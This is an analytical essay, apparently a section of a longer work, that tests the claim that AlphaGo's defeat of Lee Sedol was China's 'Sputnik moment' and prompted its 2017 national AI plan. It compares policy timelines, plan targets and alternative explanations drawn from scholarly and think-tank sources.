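
### Arguments over the comparison

The Intercept objected that the comparison gets the Cold War wrong, because Sputnik was a very simple device and did not surprise the people in power. It also objected that presenting the Cold War as a contest between innovators makes it sound much more harmless than it was.

Sputnik's simplicity, however, supports the comparison. If a beeping metal ball could change what a country spent on science and schools, so could a program that only played Go, because the effect depends on how people interpret the event. The Council on Foreign Relations article defends the comparison on these grounds, arguing that China learned from AlphaGo both that AI would be decisive for economic and military power and that it was behind in AI.

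Hass and Balin are more concerned with how such language affects policy. They criticize the habit of describing relations between the United States and China as a new Cold War or an arms race, which they think has "done more to conceal than clarify", though they do not single out the Sputnik phrase. If Americans treat every Chinese advance as a loss, they have less reason to cooperate on shared dangers, such as a crisis in which military AI escalates the fighting too fast for people to control. Americans may also hurt themselves by cutting ties with Chinese researchers and companies, since the two countries write many papers together and invest heavily in each other's AI firms. Hass and Balin considered China's plan to lead the world in AI "more ambition than achievement to date".

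Yet they begin their own history of the rivalry with the Lee Sedol match, the 280 million viewers and Lee's "fever", then go straight to the 2017 plan. They reject the Cold War framing but keep the story often used to support it. I think this shows how convenient the story is, since it explains a complicated policy with one memorable event and a writer can tell it in two sentences.

In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) suggests why investors and officials might both like this kind of story. Drawing on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, Meng argues that international capital and a state focused on economic development have come to talk about AI in much the same way. Lee's account is an example, since the fever that interests investors leads directly into the government's plan. Meng's evidence is about how people talk, so we can't use it to determine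 whether AlphaGo changed the policy.

A paper from the Hoover Institution argues more modestly that China and the United States have each reacted to what they believed the other could do, and that worry about Western AI after the 2016 match "catalyzed to some extent" the Chinese government's decision to support the field. That wording leaves room for other causes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, traces the 2017 plan to China's wider economic strategy, including its search for new sources of growth and the industrial policy Made in China 2025.

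## Whether AlphaGo caused China's national AI plan

### What the plan contains

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, finished the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Kania was one of the four translators of the English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan sets goals for three dates, with a target for the size of the AI industry at each.

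| Year | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Be the world's primary center of AI innovation | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

The targets were ambitious. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) cites a market research estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required it to grow tenfold in three years. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, a later retrospective on the plan, suggests that the plan's drafters might admit the targets were educated guesses.

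The State Council's plan also called for AI to support command decision-making, defense equipment and "military deduction", a literal translation of a Chinese term for wargaming. PLA writers had wanted AI for the same uses since before AlphaGo. Defense is a small part of the document, however. In the translators' commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers points out that the government also hoped AI would hold down the cost of healthcare for an aging population, improve city transport and make officials more accountable.

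The claim that AlphaGo caused China's national AI plan implies that Chinese AI policy changed direction after one of the matches, and that officials changed it because of the match. Dated documents can show whether policy changed direction then, but there is much less evidence of what officials were thinking.

The State Council opens the plan with its reasons for it: AI had become "a new focus of international competition", other countries were publishing AI strategies, and China's economy needed a new source of growth. This part does not mention AlphaGo, but that is weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence. The State Council would be unlikely to credit an American company's Go program in an official plan, even if officials had talked about it constantly.

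### The evidence that AlphaGo mattered

The only direct testimony comes from the two professors in The New York Times. Ding writes that officials immediately reconsidered China's AI strategy after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but his source is the same Times article, so his report is not independent evidence.

Citing the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research group, Ding also writes that the biggest spike of 2016 in searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, came right after AlphaGo's victory. This is good evidence that the match made many Chinese people curious about AI, but weaker evidence about the government, which may not have cared what people were searching for.

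Baidu searches jumped again in October 2016, when the White House released the first of three reports on AI. Ding called the two spikes similar in an interview for Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019). Few ordinary Baidu users would have read an American policy report, so the second spike probably reflects news coverage of it or some other AI story from the same weeks. If searches are a sign of what influenced policy, they are about as much evidence for the White House's influence as for AlphaGo's.

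In her Hoover Institution paper, Kania credits AlphaGo only "to some extent" with the government's support for AI. She gives early American steps toward a national AI strategy as a second cause, since they also seem to have worried Beijing. Her caution carries some weight because she had read far more of the Chinese material than most people who repeat the Sputnik story.

Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, said after the first two games that Lee's losses did not surprise him, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *AlphaGo's vitory over Lee Sedol, not surprising*. He compared them to chess champion Garry Kasparov's 1997 defeat by IBM's Deep Blue, which had also seemed momentous at the time. Politicians who knew less about AI may have been more impressed.

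### Chinese AI policy before and after the matches

The Chinese government had supported AI research since the late 1980s through the 863 Program, a state fund for advanced technology. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, proposed a state-backed AI project called "China Brain". In May the government issued Made in China 2025, an industrial policy that covered robotics, intelligent manufacturing and self-driving cars. In July its guidelines for "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread internet technology through the economy, called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technology.

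The table lists these steps and the later ones in order. Most of the later entries come from Ding and from Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*. A "megaproject" is one of a few technologies that the government selects for large, long-term funding.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1980s | The 863 Program starts to fund AI research |
| March 2015 | Robin Li proposes China Brain |
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 |
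| July 2015 | Internet Plus guidelines |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Five-year plan for the robotics industry |
| May 2016 | Internet Plus AI plan |
| August 2016 | National science plan, with 15 megaprojects |
| 1 September 2016 | Experts meet to plan "AI 2.0" |
| October 2016 | First of the White House reports |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
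| March 2017 | Baidu-led national deep learning laboratory opens |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases the national AI plan |

Some accounts place AI 2.0's promotion to a megaproject later, because a news report of it appeared on 24 May 2017, the day after Ke's first loss. Even that date is before his last game, and governments don't choose megaprojects in a day. Ding also misdates both matches in one passage, putting the Lee match in February 2016 and the Ke match in May 2016, although he dates the Lee match correctly elsewhere.

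The August 2016 science plan counts against the view that AlphaGo had an immediate effect. Published five months after Lee lost, it listed the government's priority technologies for 2030, including big data, intelligent manufacturing and robotics. It called for progress in AI but did not give AI its own megaproject. Officials may have settled the list long before and had no time to reopen it. Still, if they had reconsidered AI strategy as quickly as Ding suggests, the change should have appeared in this plan.

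### When the drafting began

Four government agencies jointly issued the Internet Plus AI plan about ten weeks after the Lee match. The first sentence of *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, gives the plan's purpose as carrying out the State Council's 2015 guidelines. The instruction to write the plan therefore came months before AlphaGo played Lee. When drafting began is unclear, but the agencies had probably started before the match, because ten weeks would be very fast for four agencies to agree on a new policy. They could still have made the text more ambitious afterward.

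This earlier plan, according to its Chinese text, called for China's AI technology and industry to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2018, and for the AI market to reach the order of 100 billion yuan. The 2017 plan set much the same goal of keeping pace, but for 2020. So the government had already decided to catch up in AI. The 2017 plan mainly added the aim of leading the world by 2030, backed by the authority of the State Council.

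That aim goes back at least to AI 2.0. On 1 September 2016 the Chinese Academy of Engineering hosted the first meeting of the project's expert committee, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a notice about one of the committee's members. The Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the academy to draw up a strategy for leadership in AI by 2030. The experts planned to work on big data, group intelligence (many people or machines solving a problem together), reasoning across text, sound and images, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. The 2017 plan has the same end date and almost exactly the same five research themes, so AI 2.0 looks like an early version of it.

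The plan's origins go back further than the September meeting, since the Fudan notice mentions that a Chinese leader had already approved the idea, though it doesn't name the leader or give the date. The work may even have started before AlphaGo played Lee. In 2020 researchers from 12 Chinese institutions, many of whom had helped with the plan, published a paper that gave its dates as 2015–2030, as reported in Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020). The plan was issued in 2017, and the Chinese five-year plan then in force ran from 2016 to 2020, so 2015 matches the start of neither. The researchers may have been counting from the year the work began, in which case the Lee match cannot have started it. But they may have had another reason, and a date in a title is weak evidence.

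### Why the dates hurt one match more than the other

Ke Jie's defeat could not have given officials the idea for the plan, which the State Council finished only six weeks after his last game. By then the experts had been working on AI 2.0 for almost nine months, and it was already a megaproject. Premier Li Keqiang had also mentioned AI in the government's annual work report that March, the first time a premier had done so. The defeat could have affected the final edits or made officials keener to publicize the plan.

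The March 2016 match fits the dates much better. AI 2.0's expert committee met five and a half months after Lee lost, which is about how long a government might take to react, choose an institution and recruit experts. AI had no megaproject in August 2016, but it had one in February 2017 and a national plan in July. Something seems to have raised AI's standing over those months, and the match is a reasonable candidate.

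The order of events can't prove that the match caused the plan, because the plan also followed the White House reports, several years of rapid progress in deep learning and extensive lobbying by Chinese companies. The policies of 2015 don't prove that AlphaGo was irrelevant either, because governments often respond to a surprise by expanding work already under way.

### Other explanations for the plan

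Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) traces the plan to China's search for new growth. The economy was growing at around 6.5% a year. China's leaders had seen state-led development work in 5G mobile networks and hoped to repeat it in AI. Much of the money was already in place, because local and national governments had been setting up venture capital funds since 2005. The plan steered these funds toward AI.

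The plan's text supports this account, since the State Council complains that economic reform is "very arduous" and presents AI as a new engine for the economy. But slow growth had worried China's leaders for years and could have justified a plan for almost any promising technology. Slow growth therefore explains why they wanted a technology plan better than it explains why they chose AI or acted in 2017. Singer and Sheehan also date the top leadership's close attention to AI to 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AlphaGo's match shocked the leaders in March 2016. The Fudan notice, though, suggests that at least one leader was interested somewhat before 2017.

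Creemers sees the plan as a product of China's planning system and "not a moonshot". Chinese planners start with the main problem the Party has identified for a period, divide it into smaller problems and write policies for each. At the time, the main problem was that the country's needs had outgrown what its economy could produce, and the Party had looked to science and technology for solutions since Deng Xiaoping's time. On this view, the government was always likely to write an AI plan once AI looked useful. Creemers thinks the plan reads like a wish list, with some phrases included only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy.

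Two of the 2017 plan's other translators, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, add a motive for the people who wrote it. They think the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. There is good support for this. The ministry commissioned AI 2.0, and the plan put the office responsible for implementing it inside the ministry. Ding notes that the plan did not mention any of the three agencies that had shared responsibility for the Internet Plus AI plan a year earlier. One of them, the industry ministry, published its own three-year AI plan in December 2017.

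The science ministry also had a good claim to the job. In an essay for New America, Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich point out that it had run the 863 Program and controlled most of the central government's research funding. But the ministry's ambitions don't explain why the rest of the government went along. A minister who wanted control of AI would still have needed to persuade others that it mattered so much, and AlphaGo was an excellent argument for that.

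Companies and local governments were promoting AI before the State Council issued its national plan. According to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018), China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Robin Li and Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the speech recognition company iFlytek, both called for a national AI strategy at the annual political meetings of March 2016, which overlapped with the Lee match. At the 2017 meetings, Liu proposed making "AI+" a national strategy, according to his old university, USTC. In June 2017, a month before the national plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry.

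In a 2021 article in Global Policy, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng questioned the view that Chinese AI is a project run from the top. If companies and cities were already pushing for AI, the State Council was partly giving official backing to what others had begun. AlphaGo may then have influenced the plan indirectly, by encouraging investors and mayors who put pressure on Beijing. But Li had asked for a state AI project a year before the match, so he at least did not need AlphaGo to persuade him.

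Chinese officials may also have been responding to American policy. Kania told the Boston Global Forum that the White House reports got more attention in China than in the United States, where they had little effect. Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national AI strategy. Ding cites analysts who found similarities between the reports and the Chinese plan, but he warns that Americans may too easily assume that Chinese officials react to events as Americans would.

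*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* goes further and describes the 2017 plan as a swift imitation of the American approach. It covers 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022. Very few appeared until 2015, when the number began to climb, and the study attributes the growth to AlphaGo, the Third Offset and the White House reports. The most cited and most downloaded of the articles explained how AlphaGo worked and how the military could use it. The articles give the views of officers, engineers and scholars, which may differ from those of the people who wrote the plan.

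The Chinese experts began work on a strategy for 2030 at the AI 2.0 meeting, about six weeks before the White House published anything, so China cannot have got the original idea for its plan from the White House reports. This is a problem for the imitation theory, but the reports could still have influenced the plan's content and helped to persuade the government to make AI 2.0 a megaproject four months later. The same could be said of AlphaGo, though the reports resemble the Chinese plan much more closely than a Go match does. The State Council also refers directly to other countries' AI strategies when it explains why China needs its own.

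### Speeding up a policy that already existed

People who believe in the Sputnik moment can reasonably reply to the timeline that AlphaGo could have changed China's AI policy without creating it. A shock can lead a government to act sooner, spend more or move a subject from a ministry's agenda to the cabinet's. On this view, AlphaGo made an existing interest in AI urgent. AI's rise as a policy priority between August 2016 and July 2017 is what one would expect if that happened.

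This claim is weaker than the original and more plausible. It implies that China would have had some kind of national AI plan without AlphaGo, perhaps a year or two later or with less ambitious goals. It is hard to test because the White House reports and the companies' lobbying could have sped up the same policy in the same months.

The date when a Chinese leader approved AI 2.0 could settle part of the question. If the approval came before the Lee match, something else prompted the project that grew into the national plan. If it came in the weeks after the match, and the paperwork mentioned the match, the two professors' story would look much stronger.
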